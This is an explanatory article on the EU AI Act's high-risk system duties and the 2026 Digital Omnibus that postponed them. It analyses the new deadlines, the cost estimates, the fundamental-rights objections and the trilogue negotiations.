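# The revised EU AI Act deadlines for high-risk AI systems, agreed in May 2026

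## What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems, and when it was first due

The AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, made several changes and added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025).

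The Act's heaviest duties concern the AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (the Omnibus), postponed those duties in the summer of 2026, shortly before the first of them was due.

Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer uses a system for anything other than private purposes. If an employer buys software that sorts job applications, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system in the EU for the first time. These definitions are in Article 3, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reprints in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act also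 applies to companies outside the EU if they sell their systems there or if someone uses the output there. It does not cover military systems or systems that serve only scientific research.

### Risk categories and the two routes to high risk

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do, and the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. Next come high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use only under strict conditions. The third level carries transparency duties, so that people know, for instance, that they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI falls into the lowest level, which carries minimal risk and almost no duties. A system can belong to two levels at once. For example, software that reads emotions from faces can be high-risk and also subject to transparency duties. General-purpose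 models have separate rules, which depend on their capabilities.

Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces its original wording. The first way, in Article 6(1), uses Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. It covers an AI system that is itself a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, if the same law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. One example is AI that keeps a surgical robot from injuring the patient. Lawyers often call these systems "embedded", but "Annex I systems" is more exact because the AI can also be the whole product.

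Article 6(2) treats AI systems as high-risk if their use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. Sorting CVs for a recruiter is one listed use. These systems are commonly called "stand-alone" because they do not have to fall under any product law. Classification depends on the system's purpose, so the same language model would be high-risk when used to rank job applicants but not when used to proofread brochures. A provider can have a listed system exempted by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption.

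### The postponed duties

Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems themselves. Article 8 requires a system to comply with Articles 9 to 15, taking into account its intended purpose and the state of the art.

Article 9 requires a risk management system, meaning a documented process rather than software. The provider identifies what could go wrong for people's health, safety or fundamental rights, estimates how serious it is, takes measures against it and tests whether they work. Any remaining risk must be acceptable. According to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reprints the Act, the provider must also consider whether the AI system could harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The process continues for as long as the AI system is in use.

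Article 10 requires the data sets used to train, validate and test a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and correct them. This is probably the hardest article to comply with for a CV sorter, because the obvious training data are a company's past hiring decisions, which reflect any prejudice that went into them.

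Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation before the sale, detailed enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the European Union has now opened to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically so that someone can later trace what happened. Article 13 requires instructions that allow the deployer to interpret the output and know the system's limits.

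Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that a person can follow what it is doing, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article also addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against attackers who tamper with the training data.

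The Act words these requirements in general terms. Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and Article 10 has no test for when data are representative enough. Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the detail. These are European technical standards, and once the Official Journal cites one, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, a provider can still comply, but it has to work out what the general wording means and then defend its interpretation.

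Articles 16 to 27 set duties for the people and organisations that supply or use the system. Article 16 lists the provider's duties, the first of which is to make sure that the system meets Articles 8 to 15. The provider also needs a quality management system (Article 17), which may be simpler in a smaller company. It must keep the documentation for ten years (Article 18) and the logs for at least six months (Article 19), fix or withdraw a system that turns out not to comply (Article 20) and cooperate with the authorities (Article 21).

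Article 16 also requires the provider to put the system through a conformity assessment before sale, to check that it meets the requirements. Depending on the system, the provider does this alone or brings in a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the job. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may currently need a notified body.

Articles 22 to 24 cover importers, distributors and the EU representatives of foreign providers. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider, with all the duties above, if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider this way. The original provider must then help, and the Omnibus specifies that it must hand over technical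 documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses from the start.

Deployers have lighter duties. Under Article 26, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), they must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also tell their workers before using such a system on them. Article 27 requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes whom the system could harm and how. These deployers are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers for certain uses. They may now reuse parts of the impact assessment they have already made under data protection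 law.

### Fines

Article 99 of the Act caps the fine for breaching most of these duties at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two figures, and the European Union has extended this rule to small mid-caps. The maximum fine for a small mid-cap with a turnover of 100 million euros therefore fell from 15 million euros to 3 million.

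The cap on fines applies only to breaches of listed articles. Articles 8 to 15 are not listed, but this makes little difference because a provider whose system falls short of them breaches Article 16, which is listed. The omission of Article 27 matters more. A public body that skips its impact assessment may still face a penalty, because member states must set penalties for every kind of infringement, but the size could vary by country. The Omnibus added the duties to cooperate and share information under Article 25 to the list. It also allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for some systems, to fine companies under its authority for breaching any provision that applies to them, whether or not it is listed.

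### How Chapter III is divided

The duties in Articles 8 to 27 belong to Chapter III of the Act, which covers Articles 6 to 49 in five sections. These sections matter because the Omnibus specifies what it postpones by section.

- Section 1 (Articles 6 and 7) determines which systems are high-risk.
- Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) holds the requirements for the systems.
- Section 3 (Articles 16 to 27) holds the duties of providers, deployers and the companies between them.
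- Section 4 (Articles 28 to 39) governs notified bodies and the national authorities that designate them.
- Section 5 (Articles 40 to 49) covers standards, conformity assessment, certificates and registration.

The revision postponed only Sections 1 to 3, except for Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish guidelines on classification. Section 4 has applied since August 2025. Section 5 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little effect for now because it regulates how providers assess and register high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply yet.

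### Entry into force, application and the original calendar

An EU law usually has at least two starting dates. It becomes law on the date it enters into force, and people have to obey it from its application date. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, twenty days after publication. Companies had no new obligations under it that day, but the date still had legal effects. For instance, the Commission's power to amend certain parts of the Act runs for five years from then.

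Even official pages confuse entry into force with application. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says most of the rules "come into force" on 2 August 2026, but they entered into force two years earlier and began to apply on that date. The distinction matters for the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates became law that day, but the duties themselves apply only more than a year later.

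The application dates are in Article 113. Its original text, as Prighter's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) reprints it, spread the Act over four of them:

- **2 February 2025:** the general provisions, including the definitions, and the bans.
- **2 August 2025:** the rules on notified bodies, general-purpose models, governance, penalties and confidentiality, except for fines on providers of general-purpose models.
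- **2 August 2026:** everything without a date of its own.
- **2 August 2027:** Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations", which means the duties for Annex I systems.

Annex III appears nowhere in that article. Its systems were due on 2 August 2026 simply because nobody had given them another date. The Omnibus gives each route a date of its own:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
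|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III (listed uses, such as recruitment) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Annex I (regulated products, such as surgical robots) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Many accounts give the wrong original date for Annex I systems. Leaseurope (2026), the European federation of the leasing industry, told its readers that both new dates replace 2 August 2026. That would give manufacturers a two-year delay, but the actual delay is one year. The mistake is understandable, because recital 40 of the Omnibus, which justifies the postponement, first gives the high-risk duties as a whole an "initial date of application, namely 2 August 2026" and only later mentions that the two groups had different dates. The original Article 113 clearly sets 2 August 2027 as the date for regulated products, and an earlier version of the European Commission's *Timeline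 for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. Manufacturers originally had a year longer than providers of Annex III systems, and now have eight months longer.

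## The case for postponing the rules, and the case against

The official case for the delay is that the rules were due before companies had what they needed to follow them. In recital 2 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council say that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. In recital 40, they also cite late guidance and late common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing. They concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would have risked significantly higher costs and jeopardised the effective application of the rules.

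The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the original proposal, explains why a late standard can cost companies money even though nobody has to use one. Without a standard, each provider has to interpret the Act's general wording for itself, and small companies have few lawyers to help. In some cases, mainly biometric systems, a standard also allows the provider to assess its own system instead of paying a notified body.

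Delays in setting up national authorities cause problems more indirectly. Each member state needs an authority that can designate notified bodies, which carry out the outside checks some AI systems need. Until a state has one, a manufacturer there whose system needs a check may have to wait, or pay extra to use a notified body in another country.

The European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, missed their deadline of 31 August 2025, and many member states had not named their authorities by 2 August 2025. The claim about costs has weaker support, because the high-risk rules had never applied to anyone. The Commission acknowledged in its staff document that it had no reliable calculations of what the Act costs businesses and relied on consultations and surveys instead.

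The Commission's surveys mostly show that companies wanted standards. In one consultation, 62 companies that develop AI named the lack of standards, guidance or other tools as their main obstacle, and 52 named uncertainty about which rules applied to them. Elsewhere in the staff document, the Commission reports that 77.5% of companies developing AI named the timeline as their main challenge, but these are apparently the same 62 answers, out of 80. The Commission also surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had pledged to meet some of the Act's requirements early. It reports that 52.5% of them were worried about the timeline, but the answer they had chosen was "delays in the standardisation processes". Either more time or faster standards could address that problem. Small and medium-sized companies seemed less concerned about standards. Only 18% of those on a separate panel mentioned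 access to standards and guidance, while 30% were unsure about the Act's scope.

Many businesses worried about the date when the high-risk rules would start to apply, and this was the most frequent concern in the Commission's call for evidence in autumn 2025. EAIF (2025), an industry group for European AI companies, called the timeline "quite ambitious" that October and doubted that the standards would be ready in time.

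### The Commission's conditional start date

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on 19 November 2025 as COM(2025) 836, tied the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of the missing support rather than simply moving the dates.

The start of the rules would have depended on a Commission decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, rather than on a set date. The rules would have applied six months after that decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after for Annex I systems. If the decision came late or never came, the rules would have applied anyway from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

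If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 March 2027, a company selling a CV sorter would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, and the maker of a surgical robot from 1 March 2028. If it had adopted the decision on 1 July 2027, the robot maker would have had to comply from 1 July 2028. The CV sorter company's six months would have ended on 1 January 2028, but it would have had to comply from 2 December 2027, the latest date allowed. A decision after 2 August 2027 would not have affected either company's deadline.

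The word "adequate" was hard to interpret. The proposal listed standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines as examples of what might count, so the Commission could arguably have started the countdown to the rules applying on the basis of its own guidelines, before any standard was finished. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a summary by the law firm William Fry, read the word more strictly, to mean that adequate harmonised standards had to be in place.

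Some in the industry liked the conditional start, including the German AI association KIBV (2026), which counted it among several "meaningful steps" in the proposal. It was somewhat fair, because companies would have had to follow the rules only once someone had explained how, or from the latest start date, whichever came first.

### Why the Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates

The mechanism's weakness was that nobody could plan around it. William Fry pointed out that nobody knew when the standards would be ready or when the Commission would decide, and advised companies to keep preparing. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, from a civil society project on digital policy, described the date as "a moving target" because the Commission could start the countdown early.

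If the proposal had become law on 27 July 2026, as the final Omnibus did, and the Commission had adopted its decision the same day, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied from 27 January 2027. The latest possible date was 2 December 2027. A company would have had to plan for a start anywhere in those ten months with only six months' notice, which is not much time to set up a risk management system, examine years of training data for bias and write the technical documentation. A cautious company would have prepared for the earliest date and gained little from the delay.

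The Parliament and the Council both replaced the mechanism with fixed dates. The recitals of the Omnibus don't mention the abandoned mechanism, but recital 40 gives legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays as reasons for having the support measures ready in time. Fixed dates improve legal certainty because a company can now write 2 December 2027 into a contract or a budget, which it could not have done with a date that depended on a future decision.

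The drawback of fixed dates is that the rules cannot start sooner, even if every standard is finished by early 2027. The legislators took the Commission's latest dates and made them the only dates. If the standards are early, people will wait up to ten months longer for the rules to apply than under the Commission's version. The change adds no delay if the standards are late.

The fixed date's effect on the people who write the standards is harder to judge. Under the conditional mechanism, each month of delay in the standards could have given companies another month without obligations, up to a final deadline. Companies send experts to the committees that draft the standards, so some committee members would have had a reason not to hurry. With a fixed date, companies would have to comply even if a standard were late, which gives them a strong reason to want it finished.

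A fixed date only creates pressure if people believe it will hold. August 2026 was also a fixed date, but the standards organisations still missed their deadline and the legislators moved the date. A company that expects this to happen again has less reason to push for the standards or to prepare without them. Under Recital 40, the Commission "should ensure" that support measures are in place in due time, but a recital explains a law and does not create an enforceable duty. Fixed dates are probably still the better choice because they give companies a definite date to plan around, whereas the conditional mechanism would have eased the effects of late standards without making delays less likely.

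### What the Commission expected the delay to save

The Commission's staff put the saving from the delay at 68 to 204 million euros a year. They started from the impact assessment for the original AI Act proposal of 2021, which estimated that providers of high-risk systems would together pay 100 to 500 million euros a year to comply, plus about 100 million for verification. They then estimated that these costs would be 34% higher without harmonised standards. The saving is that extra 34%:

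- low estimate: 0.34 × (100 + 100) = 68 million euros
- high estimate: 0.34 × (500 + 100) = 204 million euros

The 34% figure comes from the survey of AI Pact signatories, which ran for two weeks in September 2025 and drew 44 responses. When asked how much more they would pay without standards, 20% of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13.33% expected 50 to 80%, and 26.67% expected 20 to 50%. The rest gave no figure.

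The European Commission does not show how it averaged these answers to get 34%. One can get exactly that number by counting the top group at 80%, using the midpoints of the other two ranges, and assuming that companies that gave no figure expected no increase. That last assumption is hard to defend, and leaving those companies out raises the average to about 57% and the saving to between 113 and 340 million euros.

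The sample is also tiny. With at most 44 respondents, percentages like 13.33 and 26.67 are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered the question. The estimate is weak evidence either way, because it depends on the guesses of 9 or 18 companies, all of which had volunteered for early compliance.

The Commission also calculated the saving for a mechanism that would delay the rules until the standards were ready. With fixed dates, companies save the money only if the standards arrive before the rules apply. Otherwise they pay the extra 34%, or whatever the true figure is, from December 2027 instead of August 2026. The estimate also leaves out the ordinary compliance costs that companies avoid during the delay, which would increase the saving, and any harm the rules would have prevented in that time, which would reduce it.

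The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save 297.2 to 433.2 million euros a year. The largest fixed item, 222.75 million, came from abolishing companies' duty to make sure their staff know enough about AI. The Parliament and the Council kept a softer version of that duty, so the estimate does not apply to the law they adopted.

Estimates for a single company vary even more. The 2021 impact assessment put the theoretical maximum at around 10,000 euros for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros of verification costs for some systems. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, estimated that a new quality management system could cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up and 71,400 euros a year to maintain. It published these figures to correct another think tank, which had used them to claim that a small business could face costs of up to 400,000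 euros for one product. CEPS explained that a company pays the full amount only if it has no quality management system at all. That may well be the case for a recruitment start-up, but a maker of medical devices will already have such a system.

The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, called the savings estimates for the Commission's digital package "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warned that other effects could outweigh the savings. The first criticism seems right, at least for the delay. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and left no policy options to compare meaningfully. But there were at least three options for the dates: keep them, make them conditional or fix new ones. The Parliament and the Council later chose a different one from the Commission.

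### People wait longer for protection

The most serious objection is that people judged by Annex III systems will have to wait sixteen months longer than planned for the protections in Articles 8 to 27. Euronews (2025) reported on the day of the proposal that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat, and gave the examples of software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. Annex III also covers systems used by police and border authorities.

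Some people will wait longer because the postponement also moves the cutoff for the grace period in Article 111(2). That article exempts systems already on the market by the cutoff until their design changes significantly. Under the old deadline, a CV sorter first sold to private employers in spring 2027 would have had to meet the requirements from the start. Now it can stay on sale without meeting them, even after December 2027, as long as its provider doesn't significantly change the design.

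The EU's data protection authorities addressed the delay in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported making the Act easier to apply but insisted that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. They asked the legislators to consider keeping the original timeline for certain obligations, such as transparency requirements, and to keep any delay as short as possible, according to the text that AZOP, the Croatian data protection authority, published. *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, presents their position as firmer, saying they called for keeping the current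 timeline altogether unless this proved unfeasible. It adds that they were worried about legal certainty as well as fundamental rights.

The European Commission gave two different answers to this objection. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, it wrote that it expected no change in the Act's impact on fundamental rights, because the amendments did not alter which systems the Act covers or what it requires of them. In the staff document published the same day, it accepted that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights. It considered this proportionate, because applying the rules on time might be practically impossible or extremely expensive, which would restrict the freedom to conduct a business. The staff document is more convincing, because anyone who needs the Act's protections during the sixteen-month delay will go without them, even if their wording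 stays the same.

The Commission's argument about feasibility has some merit. In a country with no authority to enforce them, the rules would have had little effect, and conscientious companies would have borne most of the cost. But the argument does not apply to everything that the Omnibus postponed. Even without a European standard, an employer can tell its workers that it is about to use a high-risk system on them, as Article 26 requires, and a public body can write down whom a system might harm. The data protection authorities suggested keeping the original date for some obligations, which would have allowed for this difference, but the legislators postponed Sections 2 and 3 as a whole.

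### The law that applies in the meantime

People have some protection before December 2027 because the AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025. These cover, for example, most uses of emotion recognition at work and in schools, and predictions based solely on profiling that someone will commit a crime.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to any AI system that processes personal data, and the Omnibus confirms that the AI Act leaves it intact. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when a contract makes such a decision necessary, but people can then usually demand human review. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily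 on it. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets borrowers ask for human review of an automated credit assessment.

Police forces have their own data protection law, Directive (EU) 2016/680. It forbids purely automated decisions that seriously harm a person unless a law allows them and provides safeguards. The AI Act leaves this directive intact as well. At the border, either the GDPR or the directive can apply, depending on whether the authority is handling immigration or investigating crime.

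Equality law forbids employers to discriminate in hiring on grounds of sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, whether a manager or a program sorts the applications. If a rejected applicant can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none.

However, these laws mostly help people who already suspect that something went wrong. The high-risk rules are meant to fill roughly this gap. If software ranks a job applicant 400th out of 500, she will usually never find out. Article 22 may not help her either if a recruiter looked at the ranking and made the final choice. The high-risk rules would require the provider to check for bias before selling the system, and the employer to have a competent person oversee it, whether or not anyone complains.

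The GDPR's own protection may change too, because the Commission proposed amending its rules on automated decisions as part of a separate "Digital Omnibus" on the same day as the AI proposal.

The objection is weaker for Annex I systems. A surgical robot must already pass the safety checks in EU medical device law before a hospital can buy it. The AI Act adds requirements for problems particular to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Patients therefore lose some protection through the delay, but they already have much more than job applicants do.

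### Companies that prepared on time

A delay also hurts companies that prepared for the old date. A provider that spent 2025 documenting its data and building a quality management system had expected its competitors to face the same costs in August 2026. Those competitors can now put off the spending for sixteen months, and the grace period may let them avoid it for longer on products they launch in the meantime. In the Commission's consultations, consumer associations and other NGOs, along with some standards bodies and members of the public, warned that companies may stop investing in compliance at all if the work slows down. A company that prepared for August 2026 and saw the date move in July might reasonably start later next time.

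AI Pact signatories, who had volunteered to prepare early, were best placed to complain that a delay would erase their head start, but they seem not to have complained very loudly. In the Commission's survey, 75% of the signatories who named challenges pointed to ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance. Under the August 2026 deadline, signatories would have had to defend their own reading of the law before any standard existed, and perhaps redo the work once one appeared. The Commission did not ask whether they wanted a postponement, though, so the survey does not show how they felt about losing their head start.

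A company that was ready for August 2026 should be nearly ready for December 2027, because the Omnibus left most of the requirements for Annex III systems unchanged. But it has lost the period when it would have been one of the few providers able to prove that its product complied. How much that advantage was worth depends on its customers. A bank that already asks its suppliers for evidence of testing will still value proof of compliance, but a buyer who cares only about price has no reason to pay for it yet.

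### A delay without a reform

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Omnibus changes too little. She had argued before that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In September 2026 she called the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only bought itself more time. If the requirements themselves are too demanding, companies will face the same problem in December 2027.

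She is largely right about Annex III. A provider of recruitment software has to meet almost the same requirements as before, apart from some relief for smaller companies. But her criticism goes too far for regulated products, where the changes are more than cosmetic. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, which takes some systems out of the high-risk category. It also moves machinery, such as industrial robots, largely under its own product law, and allows the Commission to limit requirements that duplicate equally strict product rules.

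The Commission did not set out to rewrite the requirements, and its consultations supported that choice. Participants from all groups had asked for targeted changes rather than a major overhaul, which they thought would threaten legal certainty. NGOs and trade unions even cautioned against amending the Act at all, because they feared that it would then protect people less. The Omnibus delays the requirements but keeps them. Raposo sees keeping them as a missed opportunity, but for the NGOs and unions it is the best thing about the Omnibus.

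The rules may still change. In November 2025 the Commission launched a "Digital Fitness Check", a review of the combined effect of the EU's digital laws on companies. It intends to use the results to propose further changes in the second half of its 2024–2029 term, when the rules for Annex III systems are due to start applying.

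## Why the change had to become law before 2 August 2026

By the end of March 2026, the Parliament and the Council both wanted to move the date for Annex III systems to December 2027, but this did not yet change anything for a company selling recruitment software. An EU regulation binds people directly, without a national law to carry it out. Article 113 of the AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the general application date, so the duties would have started to apply that day without any further decision.

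Preventing the high-risk obligations from applying on 2 August 2026 required another regulation to be in force by that date. Neither a negotiating position nor a political deal could change the date, and even an amendment adopted by Parliament and the Council would have had no effect until it was published and in force. The Commission had proposed the delay, but the Act gave it no power to grant one. A national authority could have enforced the rules leniently for a few months, but companies that did not comply would still have been breaking the law.

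The law firm Ropes & Gray also warned clients in spring 2026 that the original rules would apply from 2 August if the negotiations did not finish in time. *The Digital AI Omnibus* (Angene, 2026), a DLA Piper update for employers dated 30 June, said the same would happen unless the change was formally adopted before 2 August. That condition was slightly too weak, because the new dates also had to become law by then. The Council had completed the adoption on 29 June, but the new dates became law only four weeks later.

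### What a missed deadline would have meant

Suppose that the Omnibus had still been under negotiation on Sunday, 2 August 2026, and that a company planned to launch a new CV sorter the next morning.

The company would have had to meet Articles 8 to 15, complete a conformity assessment and register the product in an EU database before selling it, or risk a fine. Employers using the product would have had their own duties from the same day. The grace period would have exempted a CV sorter already on the market before 2 August 2026 from most of these requirements, so the deadline would mainly have affected new products and major redesigns.

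The company would have had no harmonised standard to follow. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards organisations missed an August 2025 deadline that had already been extended from April. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The company could still have complied, since it needed no notified body, but it would have had to rely on its own reading of the law, and an authority might later have disagreed.

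Some member states would have had no regulator, so a company selling the same CV sorter across the EU could have faced one in some countries and not in others. Where there was no regulator, the company would have had a lower risk of a fine, but its legal duties would still have applied. For instance, a customer whose contract required the software to comply with EU law could have complained about a breach even there.

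A later amendment would then have had to deal with the gap. When the Commission published its proposal in November 2025, CADE pointed out that authorities could technically enforce the high-risk rules if the negotiations ran past August 2026, and asked whether they would pursue infringements that the legislators might later "pardon" retroactively.

Without such a pardon, the duties would have applied from 2 August until the amendment entered into force, and then stopped until December 2027. A company that launched a non-compliant CV sorter in September, before the amendment took effect, would still have broken the law and might also have lost the grace period. According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, the grace period covers a type of system if at least one unit was "lawfully" on the market before the cutoff. A product launched illegally before the amendment took effect would arguably not have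 qualified, while a competitor that waited a few weeks for the amendment would have avoided this problem.

A retroactive amendment could have avoided this by treating the duties as if they had never applied. The EU's Court of Justice allows retroactive laws only exceptionally, when their purpose demands it and they respect people's legitimate expectations. A law that relieved companies of duties would probably have had a better chance of meeting this test than one that imposed them. But nobody could have relied on the amendment in August, because it would not yet have existed. It would also have been unfair to companies that had spent money to comply during the gap.

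The uncertainty caused problems well before August. Isabelle Roccia, Europe director of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the timeline "very clunky and uncertain" in the association's column *A view from Brussels*. She wrote that the timeline gave no legal certainty to developers, their customers or the regulators who would have to enforce the rules.

Companies had to decide how much to spend on preparing for a deadline that would probably move. After the negotiations failed in late April, Oliver Belitz, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, advised them in Conventus Law to keep planning for 2 August 2026 and to treat any delay as a bonus. He told companies that had paused their work in late 2025 to restart at once. He thought those that had not begun could no longer be ready by August.

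This was sound legal advice, but expensive to follow. A company that took it in May paid for three months of hurried work towards a deadline that the Omnibus then postponed by sixteen months. Ignoring the advice saved that money only because the Omnibus became law in time.

### A separate bill for the dates

In December 2025, three weeks after the proposal, the news service MLex reported that the Commission was considering a second bill that would only delay the high-risk rules (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU AI Act delays could be separated out*). The bill would have been a fallback in case the wider package made too little progress before August. Officially, the Commission remained committed to the package.

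A recent precedent was the "stop-the-clock" law that the Commission proposed in February 2025 to postpone some of the EU's sustainability rules for companies, leaving the arguments about their content to a second bill. The postponement was in force by 17 April, fifty days after the proposal. At the same speed, a bill on the AI dates proposed on 29 April 2026 would have been law by mid-June. It should also have been easy to agree on, because the Parliament and the Council had wanted the same dates since March.

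Anyone who wanted the Omnibus to change more than the dates had a reason to keep everything in one bill, because the August deadline put pressure on the other side to compromise. If the dates had been settled separately, negotiations over the remaining amendments could have dragged on for years.

The Commission published its AI amendments alongside changes to the GDPR and other data laws, but in a separate proposal. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the AI proposal was fast-tracked so that the new dates would take effect before 2 August. The data proposals were still under negotiation when the AI amendments became law. If they had all been negotiated together, the delay would almost certainly have taken effect too late.

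### From the proposal to the April talks

The Omnibus took just over seven months from proposal to final adoption. The original AI Act took about three years, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the Council's final approval in May 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Ropes & Gray called the schedule for the Omnibus unusually fast by EU standards.

| Date | Step | Days left before 2 August 2026 |
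|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal | 256 |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its negotiating mandate | 142 |
| 26 March 2026 | The Parliament adopts its mandate | 129 |
| 28 April 2026 | The second trilogue begins and ends without a deal | 96 |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a deal | 87 |
| 16 June 2026 | The Parliament approves the deal | 47 |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts the law | 34 |
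| 8 July 2026 | The Parliament and the Council sign it | 25 |
| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes it | 9 |
| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force | 6 |

A mandate sets out what an institution's negotiators should seek in the trilogue, where the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle on one text. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the Parliament adopted its mandate by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The Parliament's and the Council's mandates both replaced the Commission's conditional start with the fixed dates that later became law, so the delay itself was no longer in dispute.

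Before the decisive talks, Ropes & Gray listed several points on which the Parliament and the Council still disagreed. The Parliament wanted a narrower definition of a safety component, which the Council had not proposed. The Council wanted to replace companies' duty to train their staff in AI with encouragement, while the Parliament wanted to keep a binding duty. The firm thought that the two sides could reach a deal as early as 28 April and adopt the law by July. In early April, Soares (2026) estimated in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that they would probably need a deal before June.

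### The failed trilogue of 28 April

The second trilogue started on 28 April and broke down around 2 a.m. the next day, after about twelve hours. Jedidiah Bracy reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that the talks stalled over AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys.

Annex I of the AI Act lists product-safety laws in two sections. Manufacturers of products covered by Section A have to meet the AI Act's requirements as well as those of the product law. For products covered by Section B, most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the EU is supposed to write similar requirements into each product law over time. The Parliament wanted to move laws from Section A to Section B. The Council refused to reopen the basic structure and offered only technical adjustments. The outcome would decide whether manufacturers faced one set of rules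 or two, and whether the notified bodies that already checked their products could also check the AI.

The German government supported the Parliament. Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted looser rules for industrial AI, and the manufacturer Siemens called for an end to "double regulation". The industry association DIGITALEUROPE claimed that getting the law wrong could add as much as 31 billion euros in unnecessary compliance costs. That is more than seventy times the yearly saving the Commission expected from its whole proposal, so the two estimates must measure very different things.

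Some of the Parliament's negotiators had doubts about its position. Brando Benifei, an Italian member, warned that a complete shift would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". A few weeks earlier, Michael McNamara, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Omnibus, had told Soares that such a shift could delay standards in the affected sectors and might amount to deregulation.

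Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the original AI Act, gave Soares the example of a doll with a built-in chatbot that tells a child to do something harmful. She argued that nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until the EU had updated its toy safety law to cover AI. This is a good argument against moving a product to Section B before its own law covers AI, but it is weaker if the new requirements start on the same day the AI Act's would have.

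The dispute about toys and medical devices was not urgent, because the rules for AI in regulated products were not due to apply until August 2027, fifteen months away. The rules for recruitment software were due in three months, and everyone agreed on their new date. But as Belitz pointed out, negotiators in a trilogue usually treat nothing as agreed until everything is agreed, so the dispute also held up the postponement for recruitment software.

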